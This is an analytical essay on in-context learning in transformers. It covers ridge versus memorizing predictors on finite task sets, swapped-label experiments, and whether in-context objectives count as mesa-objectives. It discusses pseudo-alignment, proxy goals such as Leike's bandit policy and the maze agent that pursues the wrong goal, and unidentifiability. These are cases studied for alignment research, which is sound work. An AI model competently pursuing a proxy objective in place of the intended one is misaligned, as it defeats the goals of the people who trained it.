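In nearly all the regression experiments so far, every training prompt had a newly drawn hidden vector, so the training tasks had the same distribution as the tasks the experimenters wanted the model to solve. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) made these two distributions differ. Before training, they drew M hidden vectors from a standard normal distribution, and they built every training prompt from one of them. Inputs and noise were still new each time, so a model could memorize the tasks but not the prompts.

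The training loss has the same formula for every M, but the predictor that minimizes it is no longer ridge regression.

### Two predictors for the same prompt

A model that minimizes the loss on M equally common tasks still outputs the posterior mean, but its prior now consists of M points, the training vectors $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$. The posterior mean is a weighted average of them:

$$\hat w_{M}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\,w^{(m)},\qquad p_m=\frac{\exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i-w^{(m)\top}x_i)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i-w^{(l)\top}x_i)^2\big)} .$$

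I will call this the *M-task predictor*. It gives less weight to training vectors that fit the prompt worse, and on a long prompt it gives nearly all the weight to the vector that fits best.

For the wider distribution that the M vectors came from, the best predictor is still ridge regression with λ = σ², which has weights $\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$.

Both predictors use squared error on the same examples to compare candidate vectors. Ridge regression allows any vector and penalizes long ones, while the M-task predictor allows only mixtures of the M vectors used in training.

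The noisy readings from earlier make a small example. Suppose that training used only two hidden numbers, −1 and 1, and that the noise has variance 1. For four readings with mean $\bar y$, the M-task predictor works out to $\tanh(4\bar y)$, and ridge regression returns $0.8\,\bar y$. If the readings average 0.5, the answers are 0.96 and 0.4. If they average 5, the answers are 1 and 4, because the M-task predictor can't go beyond the numbers it knows. The expected squared errors of the two estimates are:

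| Predictor | On the two training tasks | On new tasks from the standard normal |
|---|---|---|
| M-task | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Ridge regression has the same error in both columns because it uses only the mean and variance of the tasks, and the numbers −1 and 1 have mean 0 and variance 1, like the standard normal. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) makes this point more generally, describing the generalizing solution as the memorizing one truncated at its Gaussian statistics, the mean and covariance. This suggests that a network trained on only M tasks could arrive at ridge regression by learning their mean and covariance before it learns the individual vectors. That explanation is probably incomplete, since Raventós and colleagues also drew tasks from a Laplace distribution and report that their models learned the optimal predictor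 for that distribution too, which depends on more than a mean and a covariance.

### How many tasks it takes

Raventós and colleagues used eight-dimensional inputs, prompts with up to 16 examples, and noise of variance 0.25. Their main model had eight layers and trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences. With up to about 64 tasks, the model's error closely followed that of the M-task predictor, so it did as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, the model moved toward ridge regression. The M-task predictor also approaches ridge regression once the M vectors cover the space densely enough, but it takes many more tasks to do so.

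To see how further training would change this result, the researchers kept the M tasks fixed and trained on more sequences per task. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra data made the model specialize in those tasks, as one would expect. Above the threshold, it brought the model's predictions closer to ridge regression, even though the M-task predictor would have had a lower training loss. The threshold was in the same place whether the extra data came from larger batches or more steps.

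Two simpler explanations don't fit well. One is that the models had not trained long enough. But when Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller, four-layer model for four times as long, up to two million steps, its threshold stayed between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. The other is that a model with too many tasks to store remembers each of them only roughly. The researchers imitated this by replacing each of the M points in the prior with a small Gaussian cloud, whose width they chose to give the lowest error on new tasks. The transformer still did better on new tasks than this blurred predictor. Neither test is conclusive, because the threshold could move with even longer training and a network could be imprecise in other ways.

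### Ridge-like behavior that fades

Below the threshold, models can behave like ridge regression for a while and then stop, which Panwar and colleagues called forgetting. At an intermediate checkpoint, their model agreed with ridge regression at every prompt length, but by the end of training it was somewhere between the two predictors. The effect persisted across model sizes and learning rates.

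Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, followed it in detail. They trained two-layer transformers on task sets of different sizes, from a single task up to 2¹⁵, and also on unlimited tasks. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, so that they could compare all the models on a task that every model had seen. Their tasks again had eight dimensions and up to 16 examples, but the noise variance was 0.125. The outcomes were:

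- With very few tasks, the models went straight to the M-task predictor.
- With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression and then rose again as the models turned to the M-task predictor.
- With 182 or 256 tasks, the models ended up between the two.
- With 362 or more, they went to ridge regression and stayed there.

The change was visible on the training tasks too. Carroll and colleagues treated each checkpoint's predictions on a fixed set of prompts as a point in a high-dimensional space and looked for the directions in which these points varied most. The direction with the second-most variation roughly separated ridge regression from the M-task predictors, although the analysis used neither as input. As the number of tasks grew toward the threshold, the models' paths through this space bent increasingly toward ridge regression on their way to the M-task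 predictor.

### Loss against complexity

Why would a model first learn the predictor with the higher training loss? Carroll and colleagues' explanation is that ridge regression is simpler, and that simplicity counts for more early in training. They borrow a result about Bayesian inference over a network's weights. With $n$ training samples, the posterior favors the solution with the smaller value of

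$$n\,\ell+c\,\log n ,$$

where ℓ is the solution's loss and $c$ is its *local learning coefficient*, a kind of effective parameter count. A solution has a small $c$ if many slightly different settings of the weights work almost equally well. The M-task predictor therefore wins once

$$n\,(\ell_{\text{ridge}}-\ell_{M})>(c_{M}-c_{\text{ridge}})\log n .$$

For example, if its loss is lower by 0.01 and its $c$ is higher by 20, it takes over after about 20,000 samples. If its loss is lower by only 0.001, it takes over after about 250,000. Adding tasks makes the two predictors more alike, which narrows the gap in loss. It should also widen the gap in complexity, because there is more to store.

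Carroll and colleagues estimated $c$ for the fully trained models. Among models that ended at the M-task predictor, $c$ grew with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the temporary ridge phase began to appear. This supports the account fairly well because the estimates came from the networks' weights rather than the behavior they were meant to explain. But above 32 tasks, the estimates unexpectedly stopped growing. The formula also describes Bayesian inference, not gradient descent, and it implies that the M-task predictor should always eventually replace ridge regression. Above the threshold this didn't happen, and Carroll and colleagues leave the reason open.

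Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn a similar trade-off into quantitative predictions. They model a transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs. The log-odds of the M-task predictor after $N$ training steps are

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K ,$$

where ΔL is its advantage in loss and ΔK its disadvantage in complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, and then raised it to a fitted power β. The model therefore has three free parameters, α, β and γ. With these, it accounted for nearly all the variation in the regression transformers' predictions, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97, including at training times and numbers of tasks that the researchers hadn't used for fitting. Removing any of the parameters made the fit worse.

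Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, models only got closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues call this claim refuted, because in their own runs with many tasks the models approached both predictors, and the M-task predictor faster. Both observations can be correct. Suppose the predictors are 10 units apart and a model moves from 4 units away from ridge regression to 3, and from 9 units away from the M-task predictor to 7.5. It has moved closer to ridge regression, but the difference between the two distances has shrunk from 5 units to 4.5. Wurgaft and colleagues expect such models to move away from ridge regression eventually, but they are extrapolating from 100,000 training steps, and by their own formula the time this takes could grow without limit as the difference in loss goes to zero.

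The weights in their average depend on the training run, not on the prompt. Suppose the readings average 5 in the example with the hidden numbers −1 and 1. A model halfway between the two predictors would answer 2.5, the average of their answers, 1 and 4. A Bayesian who initially gave each prior a probability of one half would answer almost exactly 4, because such readings are extremely improbable under the two-number prior. So if the formula also holds on unusual prompts, a model in transition doesn't have one prior, and no single penalty describes what it does. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to prompts from training tasks, so whether it holds on unusual ones remains untested.

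*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a different explanation for another kind of task. In that task, two strategies can help each other develop even though one eventually dominates. A strategy may therefore appear temporarily because it shares parts with the one that replaces it, and simplicity need not be the whole reason.

### Architecture, speed and chance

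The threshold depends heavily on the network. For eight-dimensional tasks, it was above 16,000 tasks in Raventós and colleagues' eight-layer model, between about 2,000 and 4,000 in their four-layer model, and between 128 and 362 in Carroll and colleagues' two-layer model. With 1,024 tasks, more training moved the eight-layer model away from ridge regression, whereas the two-layer model would probably settle on it. The noise and training schedules also differed, so depth may not be the only cause. But Raventós and colleagues found that making their smaller model deeper or wider raised its threshold, and in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, widening the feedforward layers increased memorization.

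Weight decay, which pulls the transformer's trained weights θ toward zero, lowered the threshold. One could count weight decay as part of the training loss, but it is harder to count network size and training time that way.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for the causes inside the network. They replaced regression with Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one, and trained a two-layer transformer on K fixed chains with ten states each. The transformer could predict the next state by counting which states had followed the current one earlier in the prompt, which works for any chain. It could also identify which of the K chains had produced the prompt and use the probabilities it had learned for that chain.

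The researchers traced these strategies to different circuits. When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, the network went straight to memorizing. With between 94 and roughly 7,000, it first learned the general method and later memorized. With more than that, they expect it to keep the general method indefinitely.

The lower threshold depended on which circuit the network learned faster. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the counting circuit without changing what the network could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving a late layer the identity of the chain in use, the threshold rose about tenfold. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Among 64 runs that used 94 chains and differed only in their random seed, some developed the counting circuit early and others hadn't developed it by the end of training. The upper threshold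 seems to be a limit on how many chains the network can store and retrieve, although its value of 7,000 comes from extrapolating how long the general method lasts.

These results undermine the claim that the choice of training loss and data fixes every part of the in-context objective. In Carroll and colleagues' runs with 16 to 128 tasks, the implied prior changed from a normal distribution to a list of points during training, even though the loss and the tasks stayed the same. Gibson and colleagues got different strategies by changing the learning speed or the seed. A minimum of the loss would still determine the predictions, as the earlier derivation showed, but the solution a network has reached at a given time also depends on its architecture, the length of training and a preference for simple solutions.

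Lack of capacity explained why Akyürek and colleagues' small models fell short of least squares, but it can't explain the temporary ridge phase, because the same network later learns the M-task predictor. This still isn't comparable to an agent that sees the door but walks to the red object instead, because nobody has found that a network in its ridge phase already stores the M tasks without using them.

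### Which tasks the base objective covers

A defender of the original argument can reply that the model was meant to do well on the wider distribution of tasks, rather than on the M tasks in particular. Raventós and colleagues call this wider distribution the ideal one, and give the example of all the instructions that an AI assistant should be able to follow, of which any training set contains only a few. If the base objective is the expected error over that distribution, ridge regression minimizes it, so a model that behaves like ridge regression has learned the right in-context objective. Its loss on the M tasks is higher only because it has not overfit to them. Gibson and colleagues likewise suggest interpreting the later switch to memorization as a form of overfitting.

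Defining the base objective by the wider task distribution fits ordinary statistical practice, where the training set is a sample and nobody wants the model to fit its accidents. But under this definition, the M-task predictor is the one with the mismatched objective. In the example with two hidden numbers, its error is 0.07 on the training tasks and 0.43 on new ones. It does very well in training and pursues the wrong target elsewhere, which looks like pseudo-alignment. Gradient descent also leads to this mismatch, since continued training on the M tasks turns ridge-like models into M-task predictors.

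The M-task predictor's errors on new tasks could still come from a false belief rather than a different goal. A statistician who was certain that the hidden number was −1 or 1 would also answer 1 when the readings averaged 5. The Markov chain experiments provide some evidence for this interpretation. The network's memorizing circuit averages the evidence in a prompt into a single internal vector. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders that could recover each chain's probability from these vectors. When they replaced one prompt's vector with one from another chain's prompt, the network predicted according to that other chain. The network thus represents the current task, and later layers use that representation, much as one would expect of a belief. Nobody has repeated the experiment with the M-task predictor in regression.

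One can also take the base objective literally, as the criterion by which training selects the weights. Only the M tasks contributed to the gradient, so on this reading the base objective is the loss on those tasks, regardless of performance on other tasks. The M-task predictor minimizes that loss, while the ridge-like models above the threshold keep a higher one. They therefore deviate from the base objective, although the deviation is harmless and even welcome because it lets them solve new tasks.

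Wurgaft and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about whether in-context learning is Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues call the ridge-like models non-Bayesian because a different predictor is best for the M training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues respond that ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for the wider distribution and can be a rational choice even after training on M tasks, given a preference for simple predictors. The two papers agree on what the models compute and disagree only about which assumptions to use when judging it.

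When the number of training tasks, M, is limited, we have to specify which distribution the base objective covers before calling either the ridge predictor or the M-task predictor aligned. This choice doesn't arise in the theoretical work on unlimited tasks, because the two predictors become the same as M grows. Calling a model aligned both during its ridge phase and after it switches to the M-task predictor implies that the base objective changed during training, even though the loss stayed the same.

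## When the prompt does not settle what to optimize

In the regression experiments, every example came with its output, so the prompt contained the numbers that the model had to fit. Language prompts often specify less. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* gives the example "What is the capital of Germany?" "Berlin" is a good continuation, but so is another quiz question or a rude remark about geography. A language model first has to infer which task it faces, and the post criticizes the regression experiments for leaving this step out.

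If whoever writes the prompt sets the target, as the objection claims, then a language model should also learn from labels that are wrong.

### Random and swapped labels

Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that transformers trained on sequence prediction learn in context by lowering an inner loss "constructed from its in-context data". Suppose a language model did this on a prompt containing eight movie reviews, each labeled with the opposite of its sentiment. A classifier fitted only to those examples would label the next favorable review negative. If the model labels it positive, something in its trained weights has outweighed the labels in the prompt.

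Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested random labels on 12 language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. The prompts usually contained 16 examples of a task such as sentiment classification. Random labels carry no information about which label belongs to which input, so a model that only fitted the examples would do no better than guessing. Nearly all the models lost at most 5 percentage points. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 trained further to learn from prompt examples, lost less than one point. Using random English words as labels lowered performance more, by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels from inputs in the usual way. The models apparently used the examples to identify the kind of task and the available labels, but matched labels to inputs mostly from what they had learned in pretraining.

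Random labels are a weak test, though, because unlike swapped labels they don't suggest another rule, and a sensible reader would ignore them too. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped all the labels in prompts with 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the true labels, so an accuracy below 50% meant that a model was following the prompt. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so about three quarters of its answers followed the swapped labels. The GPT-3 models fell only to chance. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, did not fall below chance.

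Training can also strengthen a prompt's influence. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) fine-tuned models on tasks with arbitrary symbols in place of meaningful labels. These models followed swapped labels much better than instruction-tuned models, although the tuning data contained no swapped labels. So the influence of a prompt's labels depends on the model's training as well as on the person who writes the prompt.

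More recent results are mixed. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. After eight examples with swapped labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the prompt in about 52% of its answers on two sentiment datasets and gave the true label in the rest. With correctly labeled examples, its accuracy was about 93%. On news topics, which have four labels, 21% of its answers followed the prompt, 44% gave the true label and 35% did neither. The paper also reports that the models "override" the meaning of labels in 0% of cases, but this figure is uninformative because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible.

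*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), by contrast, reports that all the models it tested learned swapped associations from the prompt, including two with just over a billion parameters. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that prompting alone "struggles severely" when yes and no are swapped, and that fine-tuning works significantly better. The tasks and numbers of examples differ too much between these papers to determine how large a model must be to follow the prompt. Still, *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) agrees with Wei and colleagues that larger models are more easily swayed by swapped labels. None of these experiments used the largest models of 2026, which should follow the prompt more readily if that trend has continued.

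Sometimes the labels in the prompt have too much influence. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models, with up to 8 billion parameters, a prompt of eight short descriptions, all labeled "cat". When the query described a dog, the models preferred "dog" to "cat" in at most 12% of cases, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the four models tested put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

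Liu also decoded a provisional answer from each layer of Llama-3.2-1B. "Dog" scored higher than "cat" almost every time in the middle layers, but "cat" scored higher in the upper layers. This resembles an agent that sees the door but walks to the red object. However, accuracy was measured only on descriptions of dogs, so layers that scored "dog" higher for any input would give the same result. The switch also may not be a mistake, because a language model is trained to predict the next word, and after eight lines ending in "cat", a ninth "cat" is a reasonable prediction. It is wrong only if whoever wrote the prompt wanted a classification, which can't be determined from the prompt.

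### Labels as evidence

One explanation for the partial influence of swapped labels is that they compete with a prior from pretraining, much as the examples compete with the penalty in ridge regression. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, express this in a formula. If $p$ is the model's probability of showing some target behavior, such as using the swapped labels, then after $N$ examples

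$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ describes the model's initial inclination and γ and α determine how fast the examples count against it. With γ = 1 and α = ½, for instance, a model that starts at $b=-6$ is undecided after 36 examples, and one that starts at $b=-3$ is undecided after 9.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts with up to 128 examples. Most of their prompts demonstrated a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, but one set contained financial sentences with permuted sentiment labels. On the permuted labels, the formula's predictions for held-out data correlated with the model's behavior at 0.96. The model needed many more examples to adopt these labels than to adopt a persona.

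Adding a fixed vector to the model's activations also changed $b$ directly. This changed how many examples the model needed, even though the prompt and the trained weights stayed the same. The prompt therefore only partly determines which labels the model uses.

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), models learned swapped labels well enough to clearly beat guessing, but their accuracy leveled off below their accuracy on normal labels, even when the examples filled the longest prompt the models could take. If labels only had to overcome a prior, enough of them should always close that gap. The models in the two papers differ, so both findings may be right.

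Either way, the pretrained associations seem stronger than a sensible belief about labels would be. Suppose labels in ordinary text are wrong 5% of the time, independently of each other. Each swapped example is then 19 times as likely when the author has swapped the labels as when the author has not, so eight examples multiply the odds of a swap by about 17 billion. Even if the alternative is that the labels were assigned at random, the eight examples multiply the odds by about 170. Yet Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct split its answers on sentiment about evenly after eight examples.

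That doesn't show that the model has a goal of using words correctly. A small network may be bad at applying a reversed rule, and the better results of some larger models suggest that ability matters.

### The dispute over gradient descent in language models

These experiments examine what determines the target. They don't show that language models minimize squared error, or any other explicit loss, over the examples in a prompt.

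Constructions for regression support the claim that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out that this doesn't imply that ordinary language models have such weights. For example, in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at the scale of LLaMA-7B, while the real matrices are far less sparse.

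Shen and colleagues also compared how in-context learning and gradient descent behave. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the examples' gradients, so their order doesn't matter. But LLaMA-7B's predictions changed considerably when the same eight examples came in a different order, more than they did under variants of gradient descent that do depend on order. Fine-tuning the whole model or selected parts of it on the prompt examples also produced different predictions from in-context learning. The researchers couldn't test every part of the network that might contain a smaller model, so they call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

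*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) reexamined a claim by Dai and colleagues that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning the language model itself. One of the measures behind that claim compares how the two procedures change the outputs of each attention layer. Untrained networks, which can't learn in context, still scored at least as high as trained ones on this measure on four of five datasets. On a second measure, based on attention patterns, the trained networks did clearly better on some datasets.

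Deutch and colleagues also point out that a layer in a forward pass can use only what earlier layers have computed, while in fine-tuning the update to a layer depends on later layers too. A version of gradient descent without this dependence resembled in-context learning more closely on most measures, but the similarity was still low. Their criticism mostly doesn't apply to the small regression models, because there the gradient belongs to a simple linear model and not to the transformer.

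### A reward that the policy never sees

A prompt with swapped labels still contains a label for every example. In *What is inner alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike considers what happens when there is no feedback.

He starts from meta-reinforcement learning, a form of meta-learning in which a policy (the part of an agent that chooses its actions) attempts each task several times and keeps its memory between attempts. Normally it sees a reward as it goes and can use it to improve its next attempt. Leike changes this as follows:

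1. While working on a task, the policy receives observations but no rewards, both in training and afterwards.
2. At the end of each training task, the trainer calculates the total reward and uses it to update the policy's trained weights.
3. To score well, the policy has to recognize from its observations which results are good. Its weights therefore come to contain a stand-in for the reward function, usually in a form that is hard to inspect.
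4. After training, the policy uses this stand-in to adapt to new tasks.

Leike calls a policy inner misaligned if its "implicitly represented reward function doesn't match the desired reward function" on the tasks it faces after training. Unlike Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer, his doesn't require an explicitly represented objective.

His simplest example is a bandit in which each choice returns a vector $o$ instead of a payoff. The reward is $r=f(o)$, where $f$ is the same function in every bandit, but only the trainer calculates the reward. The policy learns an approximation $\hat f$. In a new bandit, it can try the options, apply $\hat f$ to what it observes and choose the option that scores highest. If the observations come from a different distribution than in training, $\hat f$ may be far from $f$.

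To put numbers on this, suppose that $o$ has two coordinates, that the reward is the first one, and that the two were always equal in training. A policy that went by the second coordinate would have had a perfect record. Now it meets a bandit in which they differ:

| Option | Observation | Reward $f(o)$ | Stand-in $\hat f(o)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| B | (2, 4) | 2 | 4 |

The policy tries both options, settles on B and earns 2 per choice instead of 5. It explores and compares as well as it did in training, so the failure is pseudo-alignment rather than a loss of skill. More tries won't help, because the policy sees only observations, not rewards. If it could see its rewards and had learned to use them, trying each option once would be enough to correct the mistake.

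Leike's best real example is a 2021 maze experiment by Koch, Langosco and colleagues. They rewarded a policy for reaching a gem that was always yellow, then let it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It consistently went to the star. Leike grants that nothing in training indicated whether color or shape mattered, but he is concerned that the policy pursued the wrong goal competently.

### Stated and inferred feedback

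The difference from regression is easiest to see in the quantities that the two models use to compare candidates. The ridge solution minimizes $J(w)$, the squared errors on the prompt examples plus the penalty. The bandit policy maximizes $V(a)$, its estimate of how good option $a$ is after $n_a$ tries:

$$V(a)=\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i=1}^{n_a}\hat f(o_i).$$

In $J$, the outputs come from the prompt, and the trained weights supply the penalty, whose influence shrinks as examples accumulate. In $V$, the trained weights supply $\hat f$, the function that assigns a value to every observation, so more observations don't reduce an error in $\hat f$.

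The training loss also determines $\hat f$ less fully than it determines λ. In the Gaussian case, only λ = σ²/τ² minimizes the loss. In the bandit example, choosing by the first coordinate earns the same reward in training as choosing by the second, so even perfect training wouldn't favor one over the other. Whoever chooses the training data could remove this ambiguity by including bandits in which the coordinates differ, but only if they had noticed it.

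A small change gives regression the same problem. Suppose a model estimates the temperature of a room from several thermometer readings, and the training loss compares its estimate with the true temperature. If every thermometer in training reads 2 degrees low, the model learns to fit the readings plus 2. If it is then given readings from a thermometer that reads 5 degrees low, the model's estimates will be about 3 degrees too low, however many readings the prompt contains. The model still minimizes a squared error over the prompt, but the numbers it fits come partly from its trained weights, which supply the added 2 degrees.

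The objection that the in-context loss is only the training loss is therefore strongest when the prompt contains the feedback, and it weakens as the model has to infer more of that feedback. Prompts with swapped labels fall between ordinary regression and Leike's bandit, because the labels are visible but the model has to infer whether they are mistakes, a private code or a pattern to continue.

Leike sees the same risk in language models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning to follow prompts with a few examples. The trainer scores the response, but the model must infer the task's purpose from the examples, and it may plan well for the wrong purpose. He also imagines a model that learns to play new board games from written rules. If people later describe a game in an unfamiliar way, perhaps in another language, the model might misunderstand how to win and still plan its moves skillfully.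 Both cases are hypothetical, and Leike doubts that such failures would much surprise people who have worked on meta-reinforcement learning.

Leike's remedy is to retrain the policy on the new tasks, using a reward function that people trust for those tasks. This works only if they notice in time that the tasks have changed. The policy may cause the change itself. Leike imagines a game-playing model whose toxic language changes who uses it, so that it faces different games from the ones it trained on.

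Putting the missing feedback in the prompt can sometimes make retraining unnecessary. In the thermometer example, one true temperature paired with its reading would reveal the new offset, but only a model that had learned to use such a comparison would benefit.

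## What kind of difference makes an objective distinct

Training gave the ridge-like models a penalty and Leike's bandit policy a stand-in for the reward. Neither appears in the prompt, but only the stand-in looks much like the maze agent's preference for red. Whether the penalty also makes the in-context objective distinct depends on how much we require. There are three natural tests:

- Role: the model uses the objective to select among its candidates.
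- Content: the objective ranks some candidates differently than the base objective does.
- Persistence: the difference remains when the model performs competently on data unlike its training data, so it isn't just an error.

The forum post's definition of a mesa-optimizer requires the learned objective to differ in content from the training objective, while the 2019 definition requires only that it serve as the objective of a learned optimizer.

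### The criterion the model uses

Hubinger and colleagues summarize how the two objectives are related in a pair of equations:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big),\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big).$$

In the equation for $\pi_\theta$, a mesa-optimizer with parameters $\theta$ picks the policy that scores highest on its own objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. In the equation for $\theta^*$, training picks the parameters whose policy scores highest on the base objective. Since $O_{\text{mesa}}$ doesn't appear in the equation for $\theta^*$, training can influence $O_{\text{mesa}}$ only through the policy the mesa-optimizer picks.

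Regression fits this pattern closely. A weight vector $w$ is a small policy, because it gives a prediction for every possible query. With losses in place of rewards, the equations become

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat w_\theta^\top x_q-y_q)^2\big],\qquad \hat w_\theta=\arg\min_w\ J_\theta(w),$$

where the subscript on $J$ is a reminder that the trained weights supply parts of it, such as the penalty.

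If a network computes its predictions this way, $J_\theta$ is its mesa-objective. The equations allow $J_\theta$ to be the same as the training objective, so under the role test, someone who objects that the in-context loss is only the training loss has shown at most that the model is an aligned mesa-optimizer.

The equations assume that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy by its own criterion, but a single gradient step on squared error usually doesn't do that. They also assume an inner search, but the coin predictor makes Bayes-optimal predictions using only two counts and a division, with no obvious criterion for comparing candidates.

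### A different choice among candidates

The content test has its own problem, because the base objective scores settings of θ while $J$ scores in-context weights. Some critics of the 2019 framework conclude that a base objective and a mesa-objective can't agree or disagree, because they apply to different kinds of thing. This is a fair complaint about the general definitions, which don't explain how to compare a score for whole models with a score for single outputs.

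In regression, however, there is an obvious way to compare them. For a prompt with examples $D$, the base objective implies a score for each weight vector, namely its expected squared error on the query:

$$B(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top x_q-y_q)^2\mid D\big].$$

$J$ and $B$ score the same candidates. In the Gaussian case with the optimal penalty, both are smallest at the posterior mean, but they can rank the other candidates differently.

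For example, suppose that the hidden weights and the noise all have variance 1, and that a prompt contains a single example with input (3, 0) and output 10. Then $J(w)=(10-3w_1)^2+w_1^2+w_2^2$. If the query has two independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, the scores are:

| In-context weights | $J$ | Expected squared error on the query |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 10 | 2.1 |
| (3, 2) | 14 | 6.1 |
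| (2, 0) | 20 | 3.1 |

The example provides a lot of information about the first weight and none about the second, so $J$ rises steeply with an error in the first weight and slowly with an error in the second. The prediction for the query depends on both weights equally. As a result, (3, 2) has a lower $J$ than (2, 0) but a higher expected error.

Taken literally, then, the content test is too easy to pass. A model that minimizes $J$ predicts with (3, 0), which also has the lowest expected error, and its ranking of the other candidates never affects a prediction.

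Training can't correct such a difference either. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as part of a wider problem they call *unidentifiability*. In their example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the base objective depends only on the lamp. An agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light both press the button as often as they can. Training selects agents by what they do, so it can't distinguish these two, even though the delay before the reward is evidence about which objective is right. Likewise, minimizing any function whose minimum is at the posterior mean gives the same predictions as minimizing $J$, so training at best determines where the minimum lies.

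A more useful version of the content test is whether the two objectives have different best candidates on some prompt. In the Gaussian case with the optimal penalty, the best candidates are the same on training prompts, but they differ if the noise changes and the penalty stays fixed.

The rest of the ranking matters again if a model stops before reaching the minimum. In the example, each plain gradient step on $J$ removes a ten times larger share of the first weight's error than of the second's. A few steps on $J$ therefore lead to different predictions than a few steps on $B$, even though both would eventually reach (3, 0).

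### Competence on new prompts

A pseudo-aligned model must be good at optimizing its own objective, and that objective must have a different best candidate from the base objective. The single linear layer that overshoots on high-variance inputs fails at both objectives, at least if its own is squared error over the prompt.

The transformer trained without noise comes closer to passing. On noisy prompts it mostly behaved like unpenalized least squares, so it seems to have kept fitting the examples competently when a looser fit would have predicted better. This resembles going to the red object, although the behavior may only reflect an assumption that the outputs were exact.

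Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pseudo-alignment. In *proxy alignment*, the mesa-objective is something that correlated with the base objective in training. For example, a cleaning robot may value sweeping up dust, which keeps the house clean until the robot finds a way to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Leike's bandit policy is another example, if its proxy counts as an objective.

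In *approximate alignment*, the mesa-objective and the base objective are nearly the same function and differ only because the model can't represent the base objective perfectly internally. This describes several findings from regression, such as the small ridge penalty that shallow transformers applied to noise-free data. It also fits the sequence models for which regularized least squares is close to, but not exactly, the best predictor.

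Approximate alignment makes it harder to separate a different objective from an error. If a network can't represent the right objective and minimizes a slightly wrong one, the error is in its objective rather than its search. Hubinger and colleagues count this as pseudo-alignment. This kind of error should shrink as the network's capacity grows, as the unneeded penalty did in deeper transformers. We have no reason to expect a preference for red to shrink in the same way, and a larger network might pursue it more effectively.

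In *suboptimality alignment*, the mesa-objective is wrong, but some defect in the optimizer makes it behave well anyway. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that wants to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence and cleans because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It stops cleaning once it learns that cleaning doesn't destroy dirt.

In the noisy-readings example, suppose four readings average 5. One gradient step with η = 0.2 returns 4, the best estimate when the hidden numbers and the noise both have variance 1. If we describe the layer's objective as plain squared error over the prompt, its minimum is 5. Repeating the step moves the estimate toward 5 and raises the average error over training tasks from 0.20 to 0.25. The layer therefore predicts well because it stops early, and an optimizer that got closer to the minimum would predict worse. The increase in error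 is small. If we instead describe the objective as ridge regression with λ = 1, minimizing it fully causes no increase, because its minimum here is also 4.

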